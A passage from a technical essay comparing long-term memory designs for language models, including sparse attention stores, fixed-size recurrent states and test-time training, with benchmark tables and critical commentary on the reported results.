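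Fine-tuning therefore allows a smaller store and makes the keys easier to tell apart. But the developer has to repeat it for every new model, and the model's skill at using the store may not carry over fully to new tasks. *ElasticMem* (2026) describes a Qwen model that learned to use a memory of vectors on one set of tasks. It scored 72.6 per cent on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, without further training, and 84.1 per cent after training for that test.

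### Facts compiled into keys and values

Some recent work still gives a finished model keys and values directly, but selects them with separate software instead of attention. In *Knowledge Capsules*, Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026) have a model extract facts from documents as triples, such as "SFTSV infection, causes, fever" (SFTSV is a virus). The model then processes each fact as a short sentence, and the software saves the resulting keys and values. When a question arrives, the software finds the names in it, follows links between facts in a graph, and puts the saved keys and values for the best matches in front of the prompt. It also adds the original sentences to the prompt as text.

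The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers. In the "vectors only" column, the software converted retrieved sentences straight into keys and values, without extracting facts or using the graph:

| Model and test | No retrieval | Vectors only | Text found through the graph | The same text plus fact vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general questions | 20.0 | 14.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
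| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing several facts | 16.7 | 15.8 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, drug interactions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B, drug interactions | 0.0 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 33.3 |

Vectors alone were useless or harmful. Most of the improvement came from text. The fact vectors usually added a few points at most, which is within the margin of error for tests of 100 to 120 questions. The last row is a clear exception, but its answers are drug codes that must match exactly, so the vectors may have helped Mistral produce the right code or just the right format.

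*Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size* (2026) goes further in the same direction by optimising one vector per fact. The vector makes an unchanged model reproduce a particular sentence after the source text and its KV cache are gone. A name in the question selects the vector, and the model answers from the reconstructed sentence. But a sentence like "We renamed the server Heron." takes only 28 bytes as text, so I find it hard to see what the vector adds.

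Both methods also give up the main advantage of attention over document search. If the software selects facts by the names in a question, a request to install an update won't retrieve a relevant remark about payroll.

### Moving a memory to another model

Like a saved KV cache, stored keys and values may be useless to a new model, so researchers have begun to build translators. In *From Portable Memory to Adaptive Memory* (2026), a talk about a paper at the NeurIPS conference, Mingyuan Li describes removing a learned memory from one model, freezing it, and attaching it to models from other families. The memory consistently helped the new models, but how much it helped depended on training a small "reader" network for each one. This memory holds learned knowledge, so the result is not yet evidence about one user's session. *RPMem* (2026) deals with sessions directly and reuses the network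 that encodes them, but each new model needs its own decoder, which the researchers trained on 664,128 sessions.

A model can use text memories written by another model without any translation step. In *ContextFact* (2026), five models each built text memories from long conversations, and each answered questions from the memories of all five. In one version of the system, changing the model that built the memory changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points, while changing the model that read it changed accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 points. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents also benefit from notes written by other models, though they do best with their own.

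A provider without a suitable reader network would have to recompute the keys and values from the original conversation, so it would also need to keep the transcript, at least for any session that might continue after the model is replaced.

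## Stores of millions of tokens with learned selection

InfLLM's search scored 97 per cent on a lookup test with one model and 5 per cent with another, probably because it relies on the queries and keys that each model learned for ordinary attention. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to pick one passage out of ten thousand. Several designs from 2026 therefore train a selector, the part of the model that determines which stored entries attention reads.

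### How to train a choice

When a model reads only the top k entries, each entry is either read or ignored. Suppose the model reads 16 documents and the one about Heron ranks 17th. Raising that document's score slightly would not change the output, so the usual loss gives no gradient to raise it.

One remedy is to label the relevant documents in the training data and add a second loss that compares scores directly:

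loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the score of a relevant document, the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the irrelevant ones, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 2.14 if the relevant document scores 0.4 and two irrelevant ones score 0.6 and 0.2. If the relevant document scores 0.6 and the irrelevant ones score 0.4 and 0.2, the loss drops to 0.14. Every document in the comparison affects the loss, including those the model did not read, so training can move the document in 17th place up the ranking.

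The other remedy trains the selector to imitate full attention. The original model processes a training text with full attention, and the selector learns to predict how much attention each passage got. This needs no labels, but the selector learns to find only what full attention would have found, and only from texts short enough for full attention to be practical.

### When a cache becomes a memory

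Sparse attention over a KV cache and a search of an external key-value memory can use the same calculation. They differ in how the entries are produced. With sparse attention, the application sends the whole text, the model processes it in order, and all of it counts towards the context window. With an external memory, the software can prepare the entries beforehand, often in separate pieces, and a later request contains only the new question.

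Preparing pieces of text separately makes them easy to add or remove, but a piece containing "call it Heron" may not record what "it" refers to.

### Memory Sparse Attention

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSA*, added an external memory called Memory Sparse Attention to Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. The software prepares each document once:

1. The model processes the document by itself, numbering its tokens from 0.
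2. In each of the upper 18 layers, it computes the usual keys and values. A new trained matrix also produces a routing key for each token, which the model uses only for selection.
3. The software averages every 64 tokens into a single key, value and routing key for each attention head.

When a question arrives, the upper layers search these averages:

4. The layer computes a routing query for each token of the question and compares it with all the routing keys by cosine similarity. It averages the results over the heads and keeps the best match for any token of the question. A document's score is that of its best 64-token chunk.
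5. The layer loads the averaged keys and values of the 16 best documents and attends to them along with the question, whose own positions start at 16.

Numbering each document's positions separately keeps them within the range seen in training, however many documents the store holds. But as in the Memorizing Transformer, positions no longer show what came first, so the model would have to work out the order from dates in the text.

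Chen and colleagues found that vectors in the lower layers did not capture enough meaning to select documents well. Wu and colleagues' Memorizing Transformer also did worse with its memory in a low layer.

For 100 million tokens, the averaged vectors take about 169 gigabytes, slightly more than the combined memory of the two GPUs (AI chips) in the test machine. The software therefore keeps only the routing keys on the GPUs, about 56 gigabytes, and leaves the rest in the machine's ordinary memory until a layer selects it.

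The averages are not enough to answer most questions. An average of 64 values may preserve the topic of a passage, but "Heron" contributes only one sixty-fourth of that average. The model therefore begins by writing the identification numbers of relevant documents. The software appends their original text to the question, and the model either asks for more documents or answers. In practice, the system is a document search with the search engine built into the language model. When Chen and colleagues left out the original text, the average score on four tests fell from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5.

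Repeating the search helps with questions that need several facts. On HotpotQA, a test of such questions, the score fell from 4.02 to 3.25 without repeated searches.

### What 159 billion tokens of training bought

Chen and colleagues trained the model on another 159 billion tokens, containing 17.9 million queries with labelled relevant documents. The main task was to write the identification numbers of the relevant documents. They then fine-tuned the model on question answering, with memories of up to 8,000 tokens and later 64,000. Without the retrieval training, the average score on the same four tests fell from 3.69 to 2.54.

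The headline result comes from one dataset, MS MARCO, which consists of questions and short web passages. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 5, and the average score fell by less than 9 per cent, from 4.02 to 3.67, as the memory grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. The unmodified Qwen3-4B had dropped below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens.

The comparison with document search covers nine datasets, with memories of between 277,000 and 10 million tokens. The document search systems in the table retrieved 100 candidates, re-sorted them with a second model and gave the best ten to the model that answered. The last column leaves out the two datasets on which Memory Sparse Attention had its largest leads over the 235-billion-parameter system:

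| System | Size of answering model | Average, nine datasets | Average without MS MARCO and 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 4 billion | 3.37 | 3.45 |
| Document search | 235 billion | 3.58 | 3.66 |
| Memory Sparse Attention | 4 billion | 3.76 | 3.63 |

Memory Sparse Attention has a fairly broad lead over document search with a model of the same size, but its lead over document search with the much larger model depends on two datasets. On MS MARCO, it scored 3.20 after the first round of fine-tuning, close to document search at about 3.0, and 4.14 after the second. The memory design was the same both times, so the second round of training raised the score, perhaps partly by teaching the model what kind of answer the graders expected. The document search systems used standard models without this training.

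### What the question-answering tests leave out

The nine datasets are fixed collections, not records of one user's work, so the tests don't involve writing to the store during a session or replacing an old fact with a new one. The extra text is also easier to ignore than the material from the Heron project would be. An article on volcanoes is easy to rule out when the question is about a film, but finding the server's name would mean picking it out of three million tokens about the same server.

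Every test question also asks for something that the stored documents contain. The payroll example is harder, because a request to install an update doesn't ask about payroll. Training a selector to match questions with their answers gives it few examples of retrieving a warning that nobody asked for.

Some tasks, such as learning the unstated rule behind the user's 200 alarms, depend on many passages at once. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when evidence from several documents is closely connected.

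### MemOnce

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemOnce*, describe a store that can do without the original text. They adapted Qwen3.5-4B, in which only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention. The other 24 carry information forward in a fixed-size state. MemOnce works in four steps:

1. The software cuts the history into segments of 512 tokens, and the model processes them. The software saves the final-layer vectors of the last 64 tokens in each segment, or one in eight. Because these tokens come last, they can gather information from the rest of the segment.
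2. A small network turns the last of these vectors into an index entry of 1,024 numbers.
3. When new input arrives, the same network produces an index vector for it. The software selects the 64 older segments with the most similar entries, puts them in their original order and adds the 16 most recent segments.
4. For each of the eight attention layers, a trained projection turns the saved vectors into keys and values that suit that layer. The model then writes its answer with its original weights.

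A standard cache stores separate keys and values for every attention layer. MemOnce stores one vector and computes the keys and values when needed, which saves space but requires some extra computation.

Nie and colleagues trained these parts on a million conversations, averaging about 7,100 tokens each. A larger Qwen model wrote the reference answers and marked which earlier turns contained the evidence. These marks were the training labels for the selector.

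MemOnce searches once per input, so a single vector determines everything the model can retrieve while it writes the answer. Given "install the update", the model would retrieve the segment about payroll only if its vector were similar to the input's. In a Memorizing Transformer, every head searches again for every token. Searching once per input would limit an agent less if it worked in short turns, since each turn brings a new search.

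Searching once is much faster than searching in every layer. M+, a memory model from 2025, uses trained selectors in each of its 32 layers. With a history of 128,000 tokens, it took 772 milliseconds to retrieve its memories and moved 1,150 megabytes to the GPU. MemOnce, which searches once, took 64 milliseconds and moved 20 megabytes.

### The 1,313-fold saving

At a million tokens, the KV cache of the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B takes 32 gigabytes of GPU memory. MemOnce keeps only 25 megabytes of selected vectors there, which is 1,313 times less. This comparison excludes the full store, which takes another 640 megabytes on an SSD or in ordinary memory and brings the total saving down to about 50-fold. It also uses the size of the selected vectors before step 4 expands them into keys and values. At the original model's 32 kilobytes per token, the 5,120 selected vectors expand to about 160 megabytes,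 still 200 times less than the full cache.

A full store of 640 megabytes is small but no longer unusual. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a far larger model, uses 890 megabytes for the same length of text.

MemOnce also processed the million tokens in 41 seconds, compared with 287 for the original model and 1,480 for M+. It then produced 29 tokens a second, compared with 8 for the original. At 32,000 tokens, however, the original model processed the text faster, taking 0.9 seconds compared with 1.4 for MemOnce.

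### Better than reading everything?

Nie and colleagues tested recall on five sets of conversations and user histories. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Test and typical length | Full context | Document search | M+ | MemOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemBench, 4,000 tokens | 82.6 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 84.3 |
| LoCoMo, 21,000 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| LongMemEval, 115,000 | 42.2 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
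| PersonaMem, 128,000 | 43.5 | 51.0 | 38.4 | 53.6 |
| PersonaMem, 1 million | 33.6 | 45.2 | 27.8 | 48.0 |
| Average | 54.3 | 52.9 | 41.4 | 60.1 |

The reported gain of 5.77 per cent over full context is in percentage points of the average score. Most of it comes from the two PersonaMem tests, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25 per cent. The original model's score was not much higher than that at a million tokens. The result therefore shows that MemOnce beats a small model that performs poorly on long texts, but it may not beat a frontier model that handles them well.

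The comparison with M+ is also weak. M+ is built on a different model, and Nie and colleagues used the released version, although they retrained three other competitors to make the test fairer.

Document search did better than MemOnce on LongMemEval, even though it used a small embedding model and retrieved only eight passages of dialogue. A more likely explanation than poor selection is that MemOnce often had the right segment available, but its saved vectors had lost a detail that the text still contained. In a separate retrieval test on the same benchmark, MemOnce's selector placed 86 per cent of the relevant passages in its top ten, compared with 78 and 59 per cent for two specialised embedding models. Chen and colleagues' result without the original text also supports this explanation.

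Nie and colleagues report that saving one vector in eight instead of all lowered scores by less than 0.3 points. But they measured this on short tests of common sense and general knowledge, which hardly depend on exact recall of a long history.

Training also accounts for part of the advantage. In another test, the model had to combine facts from about 1.35 million tokens of encyclopaedia passages. MemOnce answered 59.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and document search answered 52.2 per cent. Without the passages, they scored 19.6 and 15.6 per cent, so access to them added 39.8 points for MemOnce and 36.6 for document search.

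Retrieving more segments did not help beyond a point. The average score on the five tests was 59.7 with 16 segments, 60.1 with 64 and 58.9 with 128. Nie and colleagues leave long coding tasks and other agent work for later research, so it is unknown how MemOnce would do on something like the Heron project.

### Selection in deployed models

DeepSeek's commercial models select entries with a component called the lightning indexer. For each new token, it computes several short queries and scores every cached entry s:

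score(s) = Σ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ), summed over the indexer's heads h

The model keeps the short key kₛ only for selection. The weights wₕ also depend on the new token, so each head's influence can change from token to token. If two heads have weights of 0.5 and 1 and their dot products with an entry are 3 and −2, the entry scores 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5, because negative dot products count as zero.

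In *DeepSeek-V4*, half or nearly half of the layers merge every four tokens into one entry, using learned proportions instead of a plain average. The indexer then picks the best 512 entries in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger one. Most of the remaining layers merge every 128 tokens and read all the resulting entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. This gives the model a coarse view of the whole text at all times, as well as the passages it selects.

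DeepSeek trained the smaller V4 model with full attention for the first trillion tokens. It then gave the indexer a short warm-up and used sparse attention for the rest of training. Wang and colleagues explain that this warm-up taught the indexer in an earlier DeepSeek model to imitate full attention. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the newer model used sparse attention from the start.

The newer model also drops the coarse layers and saves computation by sharing selections between layers. Of the 38 layers that read the whole text, only eight select entries, and the others reuse the latest selection. Five of these eight are among the 20 upper layers. The first of the five scores every entry and also marks the 2,048 most promising blocks of eight entries. The other four search only those 16,384 candidates. For a text of a million tokens, this restricted search reduces the number of scores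 computed for each new token from 6.5 million to under 2.6 million. The risk is that no later layer can use an entry outside the candidate pool for that token.

Models with this kind of selection can recall a good deal from a million tokens. On MRCR, which tests retrieval from long contexts, the larger V4 model scored 83.5, compared with 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. On CorpusQA, which asks questions about large collections of documents, V4 scored 62.0, Gemini 53.8 and Claude 71.7.

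When the smaller V4 model could reason before answering, its MRCR score rose from 37.5 to 76.9 and its CorpusQA score from 15.5 to 59.3. Reasoning helps with many tasks, but part of the gain here may come from searching the text repeatedly. Each reasoning token makes its own selection, so the model can search thousands of times, with queries that reflect what it has already found. MemOnce, which searches once per input, would not get this benefit.

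### Searching a tree

DeepSeek's indexer still has to scan the whole text several times for each new token. Recursive Sparse Attention, the design by Wang and colleagues, avoids this by arranging the cache as a tree. Every 16 tokens share a parent node, every 16 of those nodes share another parent, and so on. Each node has a key and a value that summarise everything below it. With a million tokens, the search has three steps:

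1. Score the roughly 3,900 nodes at the top, each covering 256 tokens, and open the best 256.
2. Score the 4,096 nodes below those, each covering 16 tokens, and again open the best 256.
3. Attend to the 4,096 tokens below those, together with the summaries of all the nodes left unopened.

This takes about 12,000 scores instead of a million. A text 16 times as long would add only one more level. However, if the top-level summary that covers "Heron" doesn't match the query, the search never reaches the name.

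The method therefore depends heavily on how well a node's key represents the tokens below it. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to compute these keys, with full attention as the teacher. They then trained the model itself with the tree, using only 620 million tokens in total for all the training. When they removed part of the key network and repeated the training, the score on the RULER tests fell by 3 points at 131,000 tokens and by 23 points at a million, so small errors in the keys evidently matter more as the tree grows.

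With the full network, the model scored 60.5 on RULER at a million tokens, while InfLLM, which has no trained selector, scored 25.7 on the same base model. But training a selector is not enough. A version of DeepSeek's earlier sparse attention, trained on the same data as the model that uses the tree, scored 36.8, even though it read the same number of entries and kept distances within the trained range.

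The average score of 60.5, down from 94.7 at 32,000 tokens, covers 13 tasks with 16 questions each. The model found a single planted item in 87.5 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. It answered one of the 16 questions correctly on the hardest lookup task, and scored 23 when it had to identify the most common words in a text. That low score on common words would matter for the alarms, where the evidence is spread over the whole week.

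Memory Sparse Attention scored 94.8 on RULER's eight retrieval tasks at a million tokens, while the tree averaged 68 on those tasks. Both started from versions of Qwen3-4B, but Chen and colleagues trained theirs on about 250 times as much text.

### The four designs compared

The sizes below are for a million tokens. DeepSeek's model is far larger than the other three, which have about four billion parameters each.

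| | Memory Sparse Attention | MemOnce | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Recursive Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Averages over 64 tokens for 18 layers, and the original text | Final-layer vectors of one token in eight | Entries of one or two tokens, shared between layers | Every key and value, and a tree of summaries |
| Size | 1.7 GB plus the text | 0.64 GB | 0.89 GB | About 157 GB |
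| What it selects | 16 documents in each upper layer, then documents by number | 64 segments, once per input | 512 entries for each new token | 256 nodes per level for each new token, in every layer |
| Where the store is | Routing keys on the GPU, the rest in ordinary memory | Index and recent segments on the GPU, the rest on an SSD or in ordinary memory | On the GPU during use, on an SSD or in ordinary memory between requests | Tree on the GPU, most exact tokens in ordinary memory |
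| Longest test | 100 million tokens | About 1.35 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Can it outlast the session? | Yes, if the software saves it | Yes, if the software saves it | For days, but only for prompts with the same beginning | Only if the software saves the whole cache |

A model can keep its store off the GPU without becoming slow. At a million tokens, Recursive Sparse Attention fetches at most 576 megabytes from ordinary memory for each new token and takes 8 milliseconds. Full attention takes 177 milliseconds on the same machine and spends 77 per cent of that time copying in the part of its cache that does not fit on the GPU.

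Of the four designs, Memory Sparse Attention and MemOnce come closest to a medium-term store for the Heron project. They search the saved documents or segments directly, so they don't need Monday's messages to still be in the prompt. DeepSeek's saved entries are of no use once the application has cut those messages.

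## Stores of fixed size and weights updated during use

All four of these stores grow with the text they hold. A recurrent design instead keeps a fixed-size state, so producing a token takes the same time and memory after three million tokens as after three thousand. But the model has to compress the session to fit that state, selecting what to keep before anyone asks for a detail such as the server's name.

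### Adding every item to one matrix

Linear attention, the simplest of these designs, is attention without the softmax. A query q returns every stored value v in proportion to the dot product of its key k with q. Without the exponential, the model can add up the items before it knows the query. For each token it updates a matrix S,

S ← S + vkᵀ

and it later reads the matrix by computing Sq. The product vkᵀ is a grid of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k. Once the model has added it to S, it can discard v and k. With keys of 64 numbers and values of 128, S has 8,192 entries however long the text is.

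The same trick fails for softmax attention because the exponential is equivalent to using keys of infinite length, which would require an infinitely large matrix (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Delta Memory*).

Adding all the items into one matrix causes interference. Suppose the key for the main server's name is (1, 0) and its value is (4, 2), the value of "Heron" in the first section's example. The key for the backup server's name is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is (0, 5). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6 because they represent similar things. Adding the two items gives a matrix with the rows (4, 0) and (5, 4). A query for the main server, (1, 0), then returns (4, 5), which is the right value plus 0.6 times the wrong one.

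The delta rule reduces this problem by checking what the matrix already returns for a key and writing only the difference:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the matrix returns exactly v for that key after the update. If the user renames the server on Wednesday and the new sentence produces the same key, the delta rule replaces the old name, whereas linear attention would return the sum of both.

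But it only protects the latest item:

| | Main server, should be (4, 2) | Backup server, should be (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (4, 5) | (2.4, 6.2) |
| Delta rule, main server written first | (2.56, 4.28) | (0, 5) |
| Matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, 4.75) | (4, 2) | (0, 5) |

The last row shows that a matrix of this size can hold both items perfectly. The delta rule would approach this result if the model repeatedly read the two facts in turn, but a model that reads the text once gets only one round, and each further round would cut the remaining error to 36 per cent of its previous value.

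### Why a matrix holds at most d items exactly

The matrix could not store a third server as well, however many times the model repeated the updates. In two dimensions, any third key is a combination of the first two. For example, the key (0, 1) equals 1.25 times the backup server's key minus 0.75 times the main server's. Because reading is linear, the matrix must return the same combination of the two servers' values, (−3, 4.75), whatever the third server's name is.

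The same argument applies to keys of length d. If d keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, then for any d values we choose, some matrix returns the right value for each key. Any additional key is a combination of those d, so the matrix already determines its value. Linear attention is more limited, because it returns d values exactly only if their keys are all at right angles to each other.

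More than d items can still fit approximately, with noise that builds up much as it does in a feed-forward layer. For random keys of length 1, the noise is as strong as the signal once about d other items have been stored. However, a model has many such matrices, and training can make important keys more distinct than random ones.

Gated DeltaNet, a widely used recurrent design, adds forgetting to the delta rule by multiplying S by a factor α between 0 and 1 before each write. To keep half of Heron's strength through three million tokens of later work, α would have to average at least 0.99999977. The model computes α from each token, so it could learn to keep α extremely close to 1 while reading log files, but it would have to do so very consistently.

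### Copying and recall

In 2024, Samy Jelassi and others proved that a fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. A state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ values, so a model can't use it to reproduce more than 2ᵇ different texts. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. In their experiments, pretrained transformers copied and retrieved text from the prompt far better than recurrent models.

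The Gated DeltaNet with 8 billion parameters that Cabannes and colleagues trained has a state of 2.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, the state could hold two million random tokens of 17 bits if size were the only limit, but the model loses items much earlier because they interfere with one another.

Sparse Delta Memory, developed at Meta, aims to reduce interference by making the state about 3,600 times larger. It replaces each matrix with a table. For each token, it chooses 64 rows to write and 64 to read using product keys, a method that builds many keys from two sets of half-keys. The other rows stay the same, and the amount of computation hardly changes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, nine layers have two tables each, with 230,400 rows of 1,920 numbers.

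Cabannes and colleagues trained this model and two others on more than a trillion tokens and tested them on texts of 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. In all three, most layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, and the remaining layers use the design named in the table. These are percentages of correct answers on RULER:

| Task | Full attention | Sparse Delta Memory | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
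| One item in repetitive filler | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One number in essays | 89.4 | 71.5 | 45.1 |
| One long random code in essays | 70.1 | 74.9 | 32.6 |
| One item in a text made up of similar items | 58.0 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| The same, with long random codes | 29.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 61.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

The larger state closes more than half of the gap to full attention, except on texts full of similar items. In a separate test, making the keys as distinct as possible raised accuracy about tenfold without enlarging the state. With the keys fixed, larger states still did better, so poor addressing causes part of the failure and limited size causes the rest. A week of work on one server is probably more like a text full of similar items than a single code hidden in essays.

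At two bytes per number, the state takes 16 gigabytes per session. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 890 bytes per token, would need 2.7 gigabytes to cache all three million tokens of the Heron project, if its context window were that long. The fixed-size state would therefore be larger than the cache until the session reached about 18 million tokens. Software might save space by storing only the rows a session has changed, since all sessions start from the same tables, learned in training.

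The speed advantage is also modest at present. Sparse Delta Memory produces tokens faster than full attention only beyond about 32,000 tokens of context, and at 131,000 tokens it is 1.3 times as fast.

### A state that grows slowly

A state can grow while staying shorter than the text. *Key-Value Means* (Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah, 2026) keeps the most recent tokens as ordinary keys and values and compresses older ones into rows. Each token leaving the recent window joins the row with the most similar key, unless the state is due to grow. In that case, the tokens least like any existing row get their own rows. Attention covers the rows and the recent tokens together.

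One version has 256 rows. The other has 16√N rows after N tokens, or about 2,000 for 16,000 tokens and 28,000 for three million. With 350 million parameters and training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the models found a number hidden in essays this often:

| Text length | 256 rows | 16√N rows | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 99.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| 8,000 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
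| 16,000 | 3.6% | 71.0% | 45.2% |
| 32,000 | 2.4% | 17.0% | 20.8% |

Full attention does badly in the last two rows because those texts exceed its training length, so the table doesn't show that compression beats it. Comparing the two compressed versions is more informative. When the filler was the same text repeated, the model with 256 rows still found 98.8 per cent of the items at 32,000 tokens, presumably because repeated text can share rows. Essays keep adding new material, which a fixed-size state has no room to store. Log files fall somewhere between repeated text and essays.

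### Memory as a small network that learns

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent on S, viewed as a small model that predicts a value v from its key k. With the loss ½|v − Sk|², the gradient with respect to S is −(v − Sk)kᵀ, so one step with learning rate β is exactly the delta rule. A developer can therefore replace the matrix with a larger network and train that network as the text comes in. This method is called test-time training, and it is a modern form of fast weights.

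Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the turn of 2025, stores memory in the weights of a small multilayer network and updates them during use. The network learns to predict values from keys, changes more when its prediction is far off, and gradually lets old content fade. Communications of the ACM's *Remember* describes learning to forget as part of the innovation. The limit of d exact items no longer applies in the same form because the network is nonlinear, but the network's size still doesn't grow with the text.

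Titans trains each memory layer to predict values from keys, an artificial task that may not be the best preparation for predicting text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) replaces that task with next-token prediction. Its method, TTT-E2E, therefore trains the model during use on the same loss as ordinary training.

### How TTT-E2E reads a text

The model is a transformer in which attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. It reads a long text as follows:

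1. It processes 1,000 tokens and computes its loss on each, as in training.
2. It takes one gradient step on the average of these losses. The step changes only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network, which in a 24-layer model means six layers.
3. It processes the next 1,000 tokens with the updated weights and repeats the procedure. When the model writes a long answer, it also learns from every 1,000 tokens of its own output.

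The model updates its weights after each batch of 1,000 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. The attention window has to cover at least one batch, since the weights contain nothing from a batch until the model has finished it. Each layer that changes also has a second feed-forward part that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training.

Ordinary weights are a poor starting point for this, because training prepared them to be used as they are. Tandon and colleagues therefore choose the initial weights W₀ for how well the model predicts *after* its updates. During training, the model reads each sequence as it would in use, and the loss to minimise is

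L(W₀) = average over all tokens of the loss with the weights in force at that point

Those later weights all depend on W₀ through the gradient steps, so the software has to compute gradients of gradients. In a toy model without attention, test-time training from ordinary weights barely helped. When the model began from a learned starting point and updated its weights after every token, it predicted text almost as well as one with full attention.

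### Better predictions, no better recall

The main experiment used 3-billion-parameter models and 164 billion training tokens. Tandon and colleagues trained the models on sequences of 8,000 tokens, then fine-tuned them on books at lengths of up to 128,000. TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length, and its lead did not shrink as the context grew. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2, another recurrent design, fell behind on longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

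Most of the lead came from tokens near the start of the text. It appeared even in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so memory can't explain that part. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the initial weights do better there because they need to suit only the start of a text, and later updates will adapt them to the rest. Towards the end of the text, the two models were nearly equal, even though the one with updated weights attends to only 8,000 tokens. It needs enough weights to update to keep up with full attention. Updating only one or three of its 24 layers was not enough, while updating 12 worked no better than updating six.

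The exact-recall tests look very different. These are the results for finding a planted passkey in repetitive filler:

| Text length | Share of text inside the 8,000-token window | Full attention | Window without updates | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
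| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The last column matches the second almost exactly. TTT-E2E evidently found the passkey when it was inside the attention window and hardly ever otherwise, so the weight updates did not help. At 128,000 tokens, it found 5 per cent of numbers and 3 per cent of long random codes hidden in other text, while full attention found 86 and 64 per cent.

Lack of room isn't the reason. Even the version with 760 million parameters updates 88 million of them. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, those can hold 176 million bits, whereas 128,000 tokens contain only about half a million bits that a model of this size can't predict. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models saw each fact 1,000 times, while here a passkey shares one gradient step with about 1,000 other tokens.

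Tandon and colleagues attribute the result to compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant. Their training may also have contributed. Their window was as long as the texts in the first training stage, and a model trained this way gains little from learning to store names in its weights. Gated DeltaNet also failed beyond the window in their tests, but it found every passkey beyond the window in tests by Cabannes and colleagues, who used a window of only 128 tokens to make the model rely on its long-range layers.

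The main practical drawback of TTT-E2E is slow training. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, where most training takes place, it is 3.4 times slower than full attention.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) adapts released models instead. After some further training, the method calculates a single change to certain feed-forward weights from up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt. It keeps the KV cache, so the exact text remains available. The change raised average RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The software restores the original weights after each answer, so the method improves how a model uses one prompt but does not yet store information across a session.

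### Stores trained for one document

In test-time training, a model learns from a text in a single pass. If many requests will use the same document, spending more computation on it once can be worthwhile.

A Cartridge, which Sabri Eyuboglu and others proposed in 2025, is a small artificial KV cache that stands in for a document. The model first generates many conversations about the document with the full text in its prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the Cartridge's keys and values, but not the model's weights, until the model gives similar answers with the Cartridge in place of the document. In the paper's tests, Cartridges matched the quality of answers from the full document while using 38.6 times less memory and allowing the model to process 26.4 times as many tokens per second. Creating a Cartridge takes far more computation than reading the document, because it requires generating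 the conversations and training on them. The extra computation makes sense for a handbook that hundreds of employees consult, but much less for a conversation that changes every minute.

Doc-to-LoRA avoids training for each document. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, reads the document and produces an adapter in one pass. Training the hypernetwork takes a lot of computation, but processing each new document then takes little. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested Doc-to-LoRA by measuring how much of a text's benefit remains after the text has left the prompt. If a model answers 20 per cent of questions correctly without a text, 80 per cent with it and 65 per cent after the update, the update has recovered 45 of the 60 points, or 75 per cent of the benefit.

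Doc-to-LoRA recovered 95 per cent of new facts when given one at a time, but 24 per cent when given 50 at once, although all 50 came to only 809 tokens. Even with a single new fact, the model retained only 86 per cent of its original score on related facts that should not have changed.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and others described in 2025, starts from a model with memory layers, the large tables of trained keys and values. When new text arrives, it updates only the rows that this text uses much more than ordinary text does. Learning new facts this way lowered the model's score on a test of existing knowledge by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for fine-tuning all the weights and 71 per cent for an ordinary adapter. The model learned about the same amount with each method. Sparse memory fine-tuning still needs gradient steps for each text, but it changes so little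 of the table that a provider could perhaps save the changed rows separately for each user.

### Sleep

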